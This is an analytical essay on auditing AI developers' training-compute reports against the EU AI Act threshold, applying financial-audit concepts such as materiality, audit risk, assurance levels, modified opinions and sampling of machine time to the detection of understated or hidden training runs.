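Each finding is well below performance materiality, and the total is still below 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. But the corrected figure would be 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP. Fewer than 600 more node-days of undetected training would take the model over the threshold, so the auditor could not reasonably sign without doing more work.

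In a company audit, corrections would largely solve this problem. If the company with a €20 million profit corrected €900,000 of errors, its auditor could still allow for almost €1 million of undetected errors. Correcting the compute report moves it closer to the threshold, so the auditor cannot make the same allowance. The IAASB requires auditors to revise materiality if they learn something that would have led them to set a different amount initially. In this case, materiality would fall from 2.0 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

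Small omissions can also add up over time. The SEC staff warn that errors too small to matter in one year may become material if they recur over several. The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, so ten unreported updates of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP each would close the entire gap to the threshold in the example.

A developer might respond to the missing 1,500 node-days by saying that it probably overestimated utilisation, so the two errors cancel out. The staff advise particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in something that can be measured precisely. The auditor can count the missing machine time, but utilisation is an estimate, so the auditor would need chip readings to support the lower figure before accepting the offset.

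### Estimation uncertainty and the 30% margin

A compute report can also be uncertain without being misstated. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 540* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on estimates, defines estimation uncertainty as "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". If a company sets aside €3 million for a lawsuit and the court later awards €5 million, the accounts were not necessarily misstated, because €3 million may have been reasonable given what the company knew when it prepared them.

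Materiality depends on what readers need, so it is separate from estimation uncertainty, which depends on how well anyone can measure the quantity. Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty in a compute report without changing how large an error has to be to matter to a regulator.

The standard applies to amounts of money, but auditors could use its methods on compute. IAASA gives them three approaches, which they can combine. They can look at later events, test how management made the estimate, or make their own estimate as a single figure or a range. When a developer files its notification before training, the later event is the training run, and its logs can replace the forecast. The auditor also has to review how earlier estimates turned out. If a developer's last three models all used more compute than forecast, the auditor should be wary of the fourth forecast.

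The Commission's 30% margin puts the top of the accepted range at 1.3 times the reported figure, so the range crosses the threshold for any report above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP:

10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24

For the developer in the example, the range runs from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Likewise, if a developer reports a figure between the threshold and about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, the range extends below the threshold.

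The auditor could still conclude that the report of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP follows the guidelines if the developer used a suitable method and had good grounds for believing that the figure was accurate to within 30%. The developer must also have documented its assumptions and the uncertainties, as the European Commission expects. But this opinion would not establish that the model is below the threshold.

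To establish that the total is below the threshold, the auditor would have to narrow the range. Suppose job records give the machine time to within 2%, and chip readings give utilisation to within 10%. If both errors went in the same direction, the correct total could be as low as 7.1 × 10^24 or as high as 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole range is below the threshold, so the auditor could clear the model, provided no training is missing from the records.

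If better evidence is unavailable, the auditor could report that the estimate follows the guidelines but its range crosses the threshold. The Commission's annex on training compute does not specify who should get the benefit of the doubt. One solution would be to require notification whenever the top of a developer's documented range exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer with a 30% margin would then have to notify from about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and one with a 5% margin only from about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This would give developers a reason to measure more accurately.

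Auditors should not treat the 30% margin as materiality. Suppose a developer's own logs show 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, but it reports 8.0 × 10^24. The true figure is within 30% of the reported one, so the guidelines, read literally, might allow it. But the Commission explains that the margin exists because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete, and this developer already has a better figure. The guidelines also cannot change the threshold in the AI Act. SEC staff objected to a similar practice in company accounts that in effect gave every earnings figure "a management-directed margin of misstatement".

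Bias may be harder to see when it is spread across several assumptions. The hardware-based formula multiplies its inputs, so errors in the same direction compound. A developer that understated both training time and utilisation by 10.6% would report a run of 10^25 FLOP as 8.0 × 10^24. Either figure might seem reasonable alone, so an auditor should check whether the uncertain assumptions all favour the developer.

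### Is the evidence precise enough?

Erben and colleagues stress that the hardware-based and architecture-based methods both give approximations. They suggest that regulators allow a margin of error, because driver settings, software optimisation and the chip's instruction set can all affect the count.

The study's margins are much wider than those auditors use for profit. Under its factor-of-ten test for non-compliance, a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8.0 × 10^24 and pass, because the figures differ by a factor of only 6.25. The test can detect an absurd report, but it is far too loose to serve as a materiality threshold.

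Some large gaps come from the choice of calculation method rather than from misreporting. When work in different number formats shares the same chips, the study recommends using the peak speed for the smallest format, though it accepts that this may overestimate the total. In the example, switching from the 16-bit to the 8-bit peak speed would double the result to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the auditor kept utilisation at 40%. The auditor would need to rule out this cause before calling the difference a misstatement.

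One could argue that no materiality percentage is meaningful until measurement improves. If two accepted methods can differ by a factor of two, an auditor cannot credibly promise to find errors of 5%. This is a good objection to any audit that relies only on comparing the two methods.

But the objection bases materiality on the quality of the evidence rather than on what matters to the reader. In the example, a regulator needs to know about a 25% understatement even if the auditor cannot detect it. If the evidence is too rough, the auditor has to find better evidence or decline to give an opinion. Raising materiality to match the evidence would produce a clean opinion that the regulator could not safely use.

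An auditor with access to the developer's records should be able to estimate compute to within less than a factor of two, because outsiders had to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues estimate that even frequent chip failures during Llama 3's training lowered utilisation by only 1%. An auditor could reasonably set a small percentage tolerance for machine time, which can be counted, and a wider one for utilisation.

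Even rough evidence is enough for reports far from the threshold. If the correct total could be up to twice the reported figure, a model reported at 4 × 10^24 FLOP is still below 10^25. The highest report that an auditor could clear depends on how large the error might be:

| How far the correct total could exceed the report | Highest report the auditor could clear (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 × 10^24 |
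| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Factor of 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

These limits cover errors in measuring the work that the developer declared. The auditor still has to show that no other training is missing.

A model reported at more than 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP would remain above the 10^25 threshold even if the correct figure were half as large. Between 5.0 × 10^24 and 2.0 × 10^25, evidence accurate only to within a factor of two cannot establish which side of the threshold a model is on. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, so a developer keeping up with that trend would move through this range in about a year.

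Other developers may stay in the range for longer, especially if they want to avoid the duties that come with a higher figure. A regulator would most want an auditor to check these developers' reports, which also require the most precise evidence. For the report of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the auditor would have to rule out an understatement of 25%.

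## Audit risk and the two levels of assurance

Auditors cannot rule out a 25% understatement with certainty, because they test only some of the records and some of those may be false. They therefore plan for a small chance of being wrong and word their conclusions to show how much confidence the work supports.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on a materially misstated report. Auditors commonly split it into three factors:

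audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the risk that a material misstatement arises in the first place. Complicated calculations and a strong motive to cheat both raise it. Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests miss it too. An auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, but can lower detection risk with more or better tests.

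Suppose the auditor of the 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP report wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, which is a common textbook target but not one that auditing standards prescribe. The developer has a motive to stay below the threshold, and the counting rules leave room for judgment, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 100%. Having tested none of the developer's controls, the auditor sets control risk at 100% as well:

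detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (1 × 1) = 5%

Detection risk, the chance that the auditor's tests miss an understatement of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, can then be at most 5%. If the auditor tests the controls and judges that they would stop half of all such misstatements, control risk falls to 50% and detection risk can rise to 10%.

In a simple sample where the auditor expects no errors, raising the accepted risk from 5% to 10% cuts the number of items to check by only about a quarter. Testing controls also takes time, so it is worth doing mainly when there are many records to check.

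### Which controls to test

On a large cluster, engineers normally submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that assigns servers to each job and records who ran it and for how long. Before relying on these records, an auditor has to know whether anyone can run a job without the scheduler or change the records afterwards.

| Control | What could happen without it | How the auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
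| Jobs run only through the scheduler | Someone logs in to the servers directly and trains a model that leaves no job record | List the accounts that can bypass the scheduler, and try to start a job from an ordinary account |
| Engineers cannot edit or delete job logs | An engineer shortens a run after it ends | Compare the logs with a copy that another team holds, and look for gaps in the job numbers |
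| A second person approves every change of label | An engineer relabels training as "research" | Pick label changes from the log and ask for the approvals |
| Each run records the saved model it started from | A later training phase looks like a new experiment | Trace the final model back through its saved versions |
| Staff compare job time with fleet capacity every week | Nobody notices missing machine time | Repeat the comparison for several weeks and check how staff explained any differences |

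The auditor has to check that each control is well designed and that it worked throughout the period. The declared run in the example lasted about eight weeks, so a log that engineers could edit until week six would be weak evidence about the first five weeks. If several label changes in the auditor's sample had no approval, the auditor would raise control risk for labelling back to 100%.

These controls work best against honest mistakes and junior staff acting alone. A chief executive could order the infrastructure team to change the logs and the compliance team to approve the change. Auditors call this management override, and international standards treat it as a risk in every audit. The standards also require auditors to do some direct testing of material figures, however good the controls look.

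### Why the factors are judgments

Multiplying the risks makes the model look more exact than it is. Nobody has a record of past compute audits showing how often developers misstated their totals or how often controls failed. Many audit firms rate each risk as low, medium or high instead of using percentages.

Setting inherent and control risk at 100% means that the auditor does not rely on the developer's honesty or its controls. The numbers are not measurements, since a literal 100% for both would mean that every report of this kind is materially misstated and every clean opinion is wrong.

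With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong, because audit risk is a share of all audited reports, including those that fail. Suppose 50 of 100 compute reports are still materially misstated after the developers' own checks. An auditor whose tests miss 10% of misstatements would pass five of the misstated reports, which is an audit risk of 5%. The auditor would also pass the 50 correct reports, so five of the 55 clean opinions, or about 9%, would be wrong.

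Multiplying the factors also assumes that one failure doesn't make the others more likely, which isn't true of fraud. Suppose the auditor puts inherent risk at 50%, control risk at 20% and detection risk at 50%, for an audit risk of 5%. If senior managers are the likely source of a misstatement, they may also get around the controls and prepare false records for the auditor. If that raised control and detection risk to 80% each, audit risk would be 32%.

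Tests can also fail together. Two independent tests that each miss a misstatement 20% of the time would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the two compute estimates both use the developer's token count, a false count could cause both to miss the misstatement.

The model is still useful for planning. Auditors can use it to see that they need to do more direct testing when they cannot rely on the controls, and developers can use it to see that weak logging will make their audits more expensive. A regulator should not read the model's output as the probability that a compute report is correct.

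### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* defines the two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports whether anything suggested a material misstatement. The standard still requires this work to be meaningful, which means it must raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount.

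For limited assurance on the example, the auditor might ask engineers how they calculated the total, repeat the arithmetic, compare the two kinds of estimate, and look more closely where errors seem likely. If something looked wrong, the auditor would have to investigate until satisfied that it was or was not a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also study the controls, trace the declared run to machine records, obtain evidence from outside the company, and test what the rest of the fleet was doing.

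Neither level corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) distinguishes them mainly by how much each raises readers' confidence. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports may rest on very different amounts of work. Readers need the auditor's summary of the work to tell them apart. The IAASB's staff considered the risk of encouraging boilerplate when they drafted the sample reports in *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025).

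Both levels require suitable criteria and an auditor who expects to be able to obtain the necessary evidence, according to the IAASB's answers on sustainability assurance. If a developer says at the start that nobody may see its research records, an auditor should not promise even limited assurance that the total is complete.

An agreed-upon procedures engagement gives no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of tests, and the practitioner reports the results without drawing a conclusion from them. An Indian version of the assurance standard, reproduced by TaxGuru, lists this as non-assurance work. Such an engagement suits a regulator who wants a few specific facts and can interpret them. The danger is that a developer might advertise the results as an audit.

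For the developer in the example, the main sentences of the three reports could read as follows:

| Type of work | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that it trained the model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP complies, in all material respects, with the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement does not comply, in all material respects, with those guidelines." |
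| Agreed-upon procedures | "We added up the machine time of the declared run in the scheduler's log and found 28,935 node-days. We express no opinion or conclusion on the developer's statement." |

Because of the guidelines' 30% margin, none of these sentences means that the model is below the threshold. A regulator who wants assurance of that has to ask for it separately, and the developer would have to claim explicitly in its compute report that the model is below the threshold.

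An auditor can also give different levels of assurance on different claims. According to The Accountant, a trade publication, one of the IAASB's sample reports combines limited and reasonable assurance in a single engagement. A compute auditor might give reasonable assurance on the machine time of the declared run but only limited assurance that no other training is missing. This would accurately reflect the evidence, but the regulator would get the weaker assurance about undeclared training, which it has most reason to worry about.

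### When the auditor cannot give a clean opinion

ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, applies when the auditor has found a material misstatement that management will not correct, or when the auditor could not get enough evidence. In either case, the auditor considers whether the effects are pervasive, meaning that they spread through the accounts or affect a substantial part of them. ISAE 3000 has similar rules for other kinds of report.

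The auditor issues a qualified opinion if the effects of a misstatement or missing evidence are confined, and an adverse opinion if a misstatement is pervasive. If evidence is missing and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion.

| Opinion | Situation in the example | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The developer withholds records for 3,000 node-days | "Except for the possible effects of the 3,000 node-days whose records we could not examine, the compute report complies, in all material respects, with the guidelines." |
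| Adverse | The auditor finds 7,500 node-days of training labelled "research", and the developer refuses to correct the total | "Because it omits about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the compute report does not comply with the guidelines." |
| Disclaimer | The developer withholds the records for all 71,065 node-days outside the declared run | "We could not obtain enough evidence about how the developer used 71,065 node-days, so we express no opinion on the compute report." |

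At 40% utilisation, the 3,000 node-days in the qualified case could account for at most 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That exceeds a 5% materiality level but is too little to bring the total to the threshold. A qualified opinion would be misleading if the missing records could account for 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, because the reader could not tell whether the total reached the threshold. A compute report has one central figure, so a qualified opinion will be appropriate less often than it is for a set of accounts with hundreds of lines.

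Job logs can reveal how a developer trains its models, so the developer may have an honest reason for refusing to share them. The auditor should first look for another way to get the evidence, such as reading the logs on the developer's premises without copying them. If management still refuses, ISA 705 requires the auditor to raise the matter with the board. If the possible effects of undetected misstatements are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, or otherwise disclaim an opinion.

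A developer that secretly crossed the threshold would much rather receive a disclaimer than an adverse opinion. Regulators could remove this advantage by treating a disclaimer as grounds for an investigation. The European Commission could then use its own powers to request the records that the auditor did not get.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 a group of AI researchers proposed a different scale for auditing frontier AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover safety and security as well as compute. Audits at higher levels take longer, cost more and examine the company more deeply.

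| Level | Main access | Main methods | Rough cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an online interface, some internal documents, written statements from staff | Tests for dangerous abilities, document review and interviews over weeks or a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents |
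| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, internal safety documents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, attacking its safeguards, and checking that the released model is the one under audit | $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-3, high | All models, detailed logs, and compute records with cryptographic proof of origin | Continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
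| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, model weights, and facilities at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

The designers describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They also consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, but think heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

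The scale's designers call compute accounting, the systematic tracking of what a company's machines did, technically challenging, and they expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use largely on trust. An AAL-2 auditor sees allocation records but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and cannot detect undisclosed training. In the worked example, such an auditor might notice a careless error in the 28,935 declared node-days but would probably miss a second model trained using the other 71,065.

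AAL-3 is the first level that really tests compute. The proposal's sample conclusion for that level confirms that no undisclosed run exceeds an agreed threshold, which is close to what a regulator would want to know. But the proposal recommends only AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A regulator that followed this advice would get useful safety audits but little protection against hidden compute.

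### Comparing the two scales

In financial auditing, the level of assurance describes only how much confidence the auditor's work supports. The client and the auditor decide what the work will cover as a separate decision, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance on one compute report without judging anything else the developer does. The AAL scale raises confidence, access and coverage together. Linking them makes sense because an auditor who examines only a company's best-behaved model may give a false picture of the company.

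The AAL labels share terms with financial auditing, which could mislead readers. AAL-1 is labelled "limited assurance", but its designers concede that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. AAL-2 is labelled "moderate", which auditors once used for what they now call limited assurance. Readers might think AAL-2 is close to reasonable assurance, but an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is honest. An auditor giving reasonable assurance on a company's accounts must look for material misstatement from fraud as well as error, although fraud is harder to find.

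The case for keeping the established levels for compute reports is strong. ISAE 3000 applies to almost any subject with suitable criteria, and the IAASB has built a separate standard for sustainability reports around the same two levels. Investors and courts know the terms. Practitioners who use ISAE 3000 must also follow rules on ethics and quality management, which the creators of a new label would have to develop themselves.

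The established levels leave the choice of evidence to the auditor, which is their weakness. An accountant new to AI might consider a scheduler log sufficient without knowing that some staff can bypass the scheduler. The AAL proposal is much more specific about access. A regulator could combine the two by requiring reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, with AAL-3's list of compute records as the minimum evidence.

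### How often auditors fall short

An auditor can issue an opinion with reasonable assurance without having done enough work to support it. The best public evidence of this comes from the PCAOB, whose inspectors review parts of audits that firms have already signed. They record a "Part I.A" deficiency if they believe the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it issued the report.

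In 2025 the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits and inspected 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). They found such deficiencies in 23% of those audits.

| Group of firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
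| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The rate for all firms in 2023 was 46%, as the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) recorded.

These rates measure failures to gather evidence, and the accounts may have been correct even where the auditor skipped a test. The 23% also does not apply to all audits, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random. The notes to the PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* state that the results are not a representative sample, are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, and do not amount to an overall rating. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, makes a similar point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026).

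The sharp fall in 2025 may not reflect better auditing alone. EY cut its rate from 28% to 5% in one year and credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026). But *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that inspectors may have come under pressure to go easier on the largest firms after the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

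Projecting the earlier trend forward gives a Big Four rate of 14% or 17% for 2025, depending on the starting year. The actual rate was 8%. The post puts the odds of so large a fall from 2024 happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the fall could reflect better audits, softer inspections, or a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The post describes its own explanation as speculative.

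Results from other countries give some reason for caution. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers a survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators. In that survey, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025, continuing an increase since 2022. The countries and methods differ from the PCAOB's, so the two trends are not directly comparable.

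For compute reports, the types of audit deficiency matter more than the overall rate. Ho and Flook report that at BDO and Grant Thornton, which had the highest deficiency rates of the six largest firms, the most common deficiencies involved testing estimates and testing the data or reports that the auditors relied on. A compute report is an estimate built on the developer's own logs, so its auditors would have to do both kinds of testing. At BDO the deficiency rate was 86% in 2023 and 34% in 2025. Auditors of compute reports would start with less experience than these firms have with financial accounts, so a regulator should expect many early failures unless someone also inspects the auditors' work.

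### What the law could require

Like the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed, does not require an audit of training compute. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the California act sets no level of assurance for that work.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The audits would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties. The bill used a compute threshold to decide which models fell under those duties, so a developer that understated its compute might have escaped the audit.

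The EU has a more developed model for auditing large online services. Its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The Commission's rules for these audits require reasonable assurance and define audit risk in terms of inherent, control and detection risk. The audits cover duties such as assessing the risks a platform poses to its users, but not training compute.

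Lawmakers could write a similar rule for compute reports. If it required only "an independent review", a developer could satisfy it with a short list of agreed-upon procedures on the declared run. The rule would have to specify the level of assurance and the criteria, require the work to cover machine time outside the declared run, and apply to developers that report totals below the threshold.

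## Sampling records and machine time

In the worked example, 71,065 of the fleet's 100,000 node-days lie outside the declared run. No auditor could investigate them all, so auditors must test a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. They already do this with invoices and customers' debts, and their methods carry over to machine time quite well.

### How audit sampling works

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all the items in a population, where every item has a chance of selection, to get a reasonable basis for a conclusion about the whole. The British edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), has the same definitions.

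The standard uses "population" for both the items the auditor draws from and the items the conclusion is about, but these can differ. If a company has 1,000 unpaid bills and lists only 900, an auditor who samples from that list (the sampling frame) cannot learn anything about the other 100. The standard therefore requires evidence that the population is complete.

Tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor will accept in the population under test. It is performance materiality applied to one sample, though the auditor may set it at a lower amount.

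Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than a test of every item would. The auditor may miss a material misstatement, or may suspect one that doesn't exist and do unnecessary work. A larger sample makes both mistakes less likely, but it doesn't reduce non-sampling risk, which covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion, such as using an unsuitable test or failing to recognise an error. For example, an auditor who cannot tell training from research will still misclassify node-days after increasing the sample from ten to 1,000.

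How the auditor selects records also matters. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 servers, the period lasts 100 days, and the list covers every server in the same order each day. An auditor who took every 2,000th entry would examine only one server, every other day. IAASA warns about such patterns, and about choosing a block of neighbouring items, which tend to resemble each other.

Sometimes an auditor cannot test an item, for instance because the company has lost the document. If no other test is suitable, the auditor must treat the item as a misstatement. Under this rule, a research job with no surviving log would count as hidden training. This may be harsh on an honest developer with poor records, but otherwise a dishonest one could pass the audit by deleting the logs that would reveal hidden training.

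### Sampling the reported FLOP

Auditors often test customers' debts with monetary-unit sampling. They treat each euro as a separate item, pick euros at random, and examine the whole debt to which each chosen euro belongs. This makes a debt of €1 million a hundred times as likely to come up as one of €10,000. An auditor can do the same with FLOP:

sample size = reported total × confidence factor ÷ tolerable misstatement

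For the report of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, with a tolerable misstatement of 2.0 × 10^24:

(8.0 × 10^24) × 3.0 ÷ (2.0 × 10^24) = 12 selections

The confidence factor of 3.0 gives 95% confidence if the auditor expects no errors and finds none. It is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded to one decimal place. With the lower performance materiality of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used earlier, the auditor would need 16 selections.

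A long training run usually consists of many jobs, because chips fail and engineers restart from the last saved version of the model. The auditor lists these jobs with a running total of their FLOP, picks a random point in the first 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and selects the job at that point and at every 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP after it. This interval equals about 2,411 node-days, or 4.7 days of the run. Any job larger than this is certain to be selected. A job that used all 512 servers for one day has about a 21% chance of being selected.

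For each selected job, the auditor compares the scheduler's log with the machines' records and the saved versions of the model. If one job used 20% less compute than reported, the auditor projects an overstatement of 20% of the sampling interval, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If all 12 jobs pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the report does not overstate training compute by more than 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

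Selecting jobs in proportion to their recorded FLOP is poorly suited to detecting understated compute, which is what the regulator wants to check for. A job that the developer left out has no chance of selection, however large the sample, and a job recorded at a tenth of its true size has only a tenth of the chance it should have.

The 12 selections can still detect widespread misreporting. If the developer understated utilisation throughout the run, every job contains the error, and one good chip reading could expose it. The method also works for the earlier example, in which a developer claimed 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP to investors after using 8.0 × 10^24. Since 60% of the claimed FLOP never happened, 12 random selections have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of all landing on real computation.

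### Sampling the other machine time

To find missing training, the auditor has to sample the machine time that the developer labelled as something other than training. At 40% utilisation, a hidden 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP takes up about 7,234 of the 71,065 node-days, or 10.2%.

In discovery sampling, the auditor works out how many items to test for a good chance of finding at least one error. A randomly chosen node-day has an 89.8% chance of containing no hidden training. The chance that two are both innocent is 0.898 × 0.898, or about 81%, and each further draw multiplies it by 0.898 again. Setting the result equal to the chance of a miss that the auditor will accept gives the sample size:

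n = ln(miss probability) ÷ ln(1 − share)

If the test recognises only some of the mislabelled node-days, the auditor multiplies the share by the fraction it recognises.

| Hidden share of other machine time | Mislabelled node-days the test recognises | Chance of detection | Node-days to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2% | All | 90% | 22 |
| 10.2% | All | 95% | 28 |
| 10.2% | Half | 95% | 58 |
| 10.2% | One in ten | 95% | 293 |
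| 2% | All | 95% | 149 |
| 2% | Half | 95% | 299 |

A sample of 28 node-days is only 0.04% of the other machine time. The total amount of machine time hardly affects the sample size needed if the hidden share stays the same. But the same amount of hidden training is a smaller share of a bigger fleet's time, so the largest developers are the hardest to check this way. A developer with ten times as much other machine time could hide the same 7,234 node-days in 1% of it, and the auditor would need to sample 293 node-days instead of 28.

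The figures also assume that the hidden training ran at the same efficiency as the declared run. At 60% utilisation, the hidden training would need only 4,823 node-days, or 6.8% of the other machine time, and the auditor would have to test 43 node-days.

If one of the 28 sampled node-days were mislabelled, the auditor would have to test more. Projecting that rate to the whole population, as IAASA requires, gives about 2,538 node-days, or 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well below the tolerable amount. But with so small a sample, the true share could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, or about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The standard also suggests looking for a common feature, such as one team or one week, and extending the tests to everything that shares it, and notes that such errors may be intentional.

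A sample of node-days is useful only if the sampling frame contains all the machine time and the auditor can tell what each selected node-day was used for. Meeting these two conditions is harder than doing the arithmetic.

If the 7,234 node-days ran on servers that are missing from the inventory, the auditor could test all 71,065 and find nothing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter version of the earlier check against fleet capacity, in which the developer also proves that none of the workloads contributed to a training run above a threshold. This version still doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

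Capacity is also hard to express in FLOP. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, and that there is no simple way to deduce its rate of computation, even with physical sensors. Counting node-days avoids part of this difficulty, because each server adds one node-day per day whatever its utilisation.

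### Machine time comes in clusters

The sample-size formula treats every draw and every test as independent, but machine time is heavily clustered because a training job occupies many servers for days. For example, the hidden 7,234 node-days might be 512 servers running together for about two weeks.

Clustering does not affect the chance of detection if the auditor draws individual node-days at random from the whole list, because the hidden share is 10.2% wherever the hidden node-days lie. Suppose the auditor instead saves effort by picking four of the 100 days at random and examining seven servers on each. This also comes to 28 node-days, but the auditor will find nothing if none of the four days falls in the two weeks that contain the hidden node-days. The chance of a miss therefore rises from 5% to about 54%.

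The test results are also likely to be clustered, which is harder to fix. The figure of 58 node-days assumes that a test with a 50% recognition rate succeeds or fails independently on each node-day. In practice, one script may have disguised every job in the hidden run. If there is a 50% chance that the disguise works on every job and a 50% chance that it works on none, the chance of detection stays at 50% even if the auditor tests every node-day in the fleet. Using several different tests would help more than increasing the sample.

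Because node-days are clustered into jobs, the auditor can also examine the whole job that a chosen node-day belongs to, rather than one server on one day. The auditor could instead divide the list into strata (groups of similar items) and sample each separately. If 30,000 of the node-days were labelled "research" and all the hidden training was among them, it would make up 24% of that stratum and 11 draws would be enough. But results from one stratum don't apply to another, so the auditor would need other evidence that the node-days labelled "inference" were labelled correctly.

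### Inspecting a job or repeating it

The simplest way to test a node-day is to inspect its records. The auditor could read the job's code and settings, see which model it started from and what it saved, and ask the engineer for the results. An inference job should have left records of requests and answers. A research job that repeatedly saved new versions of the declared model would need a good explanation.

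Such records are easier to trust if engineers cannot write them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that runs training jobs itself and signs a list of each job's inputs and outputs, including the model, data and settings. Anyone can later check the signatures and compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. The prototype handles fairly simple models for image and table data. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a file since the platform recorded it, but it cannot reveal a job that ran elsewhere.

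Records that the developer produces can look right even when they are false. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trainers who skipped part of a run and filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from the part they had done. When three statistical detectors compared fabricated runs with honest ones, none ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious in more than 56% of pairs, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

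Alternatively, the auditor can repeat part of the computation. If the auditor starts from the same saved model and uses the same data in the same order, a short stretch of training should produce nearly the same model. The result will rarely be identical, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The auditor can also re-run a sample of inference requests and compare the answers.

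### Committing records before the draw

A developer who knew which part of a training run the auditor would repeat could do that part honestly and invent the rest. Proposals for re-execution therefore have the developer commit to its records before the random draw. The developer hashes each record, combines the hashes into a single hash called a Merkle root, and gives the root to the auditor. After the draw, it hands over only the selected records and proves that they were among those used to compute the root. The developer therefore cannot replace a record after learning it was selected, and it can keep the others secret.

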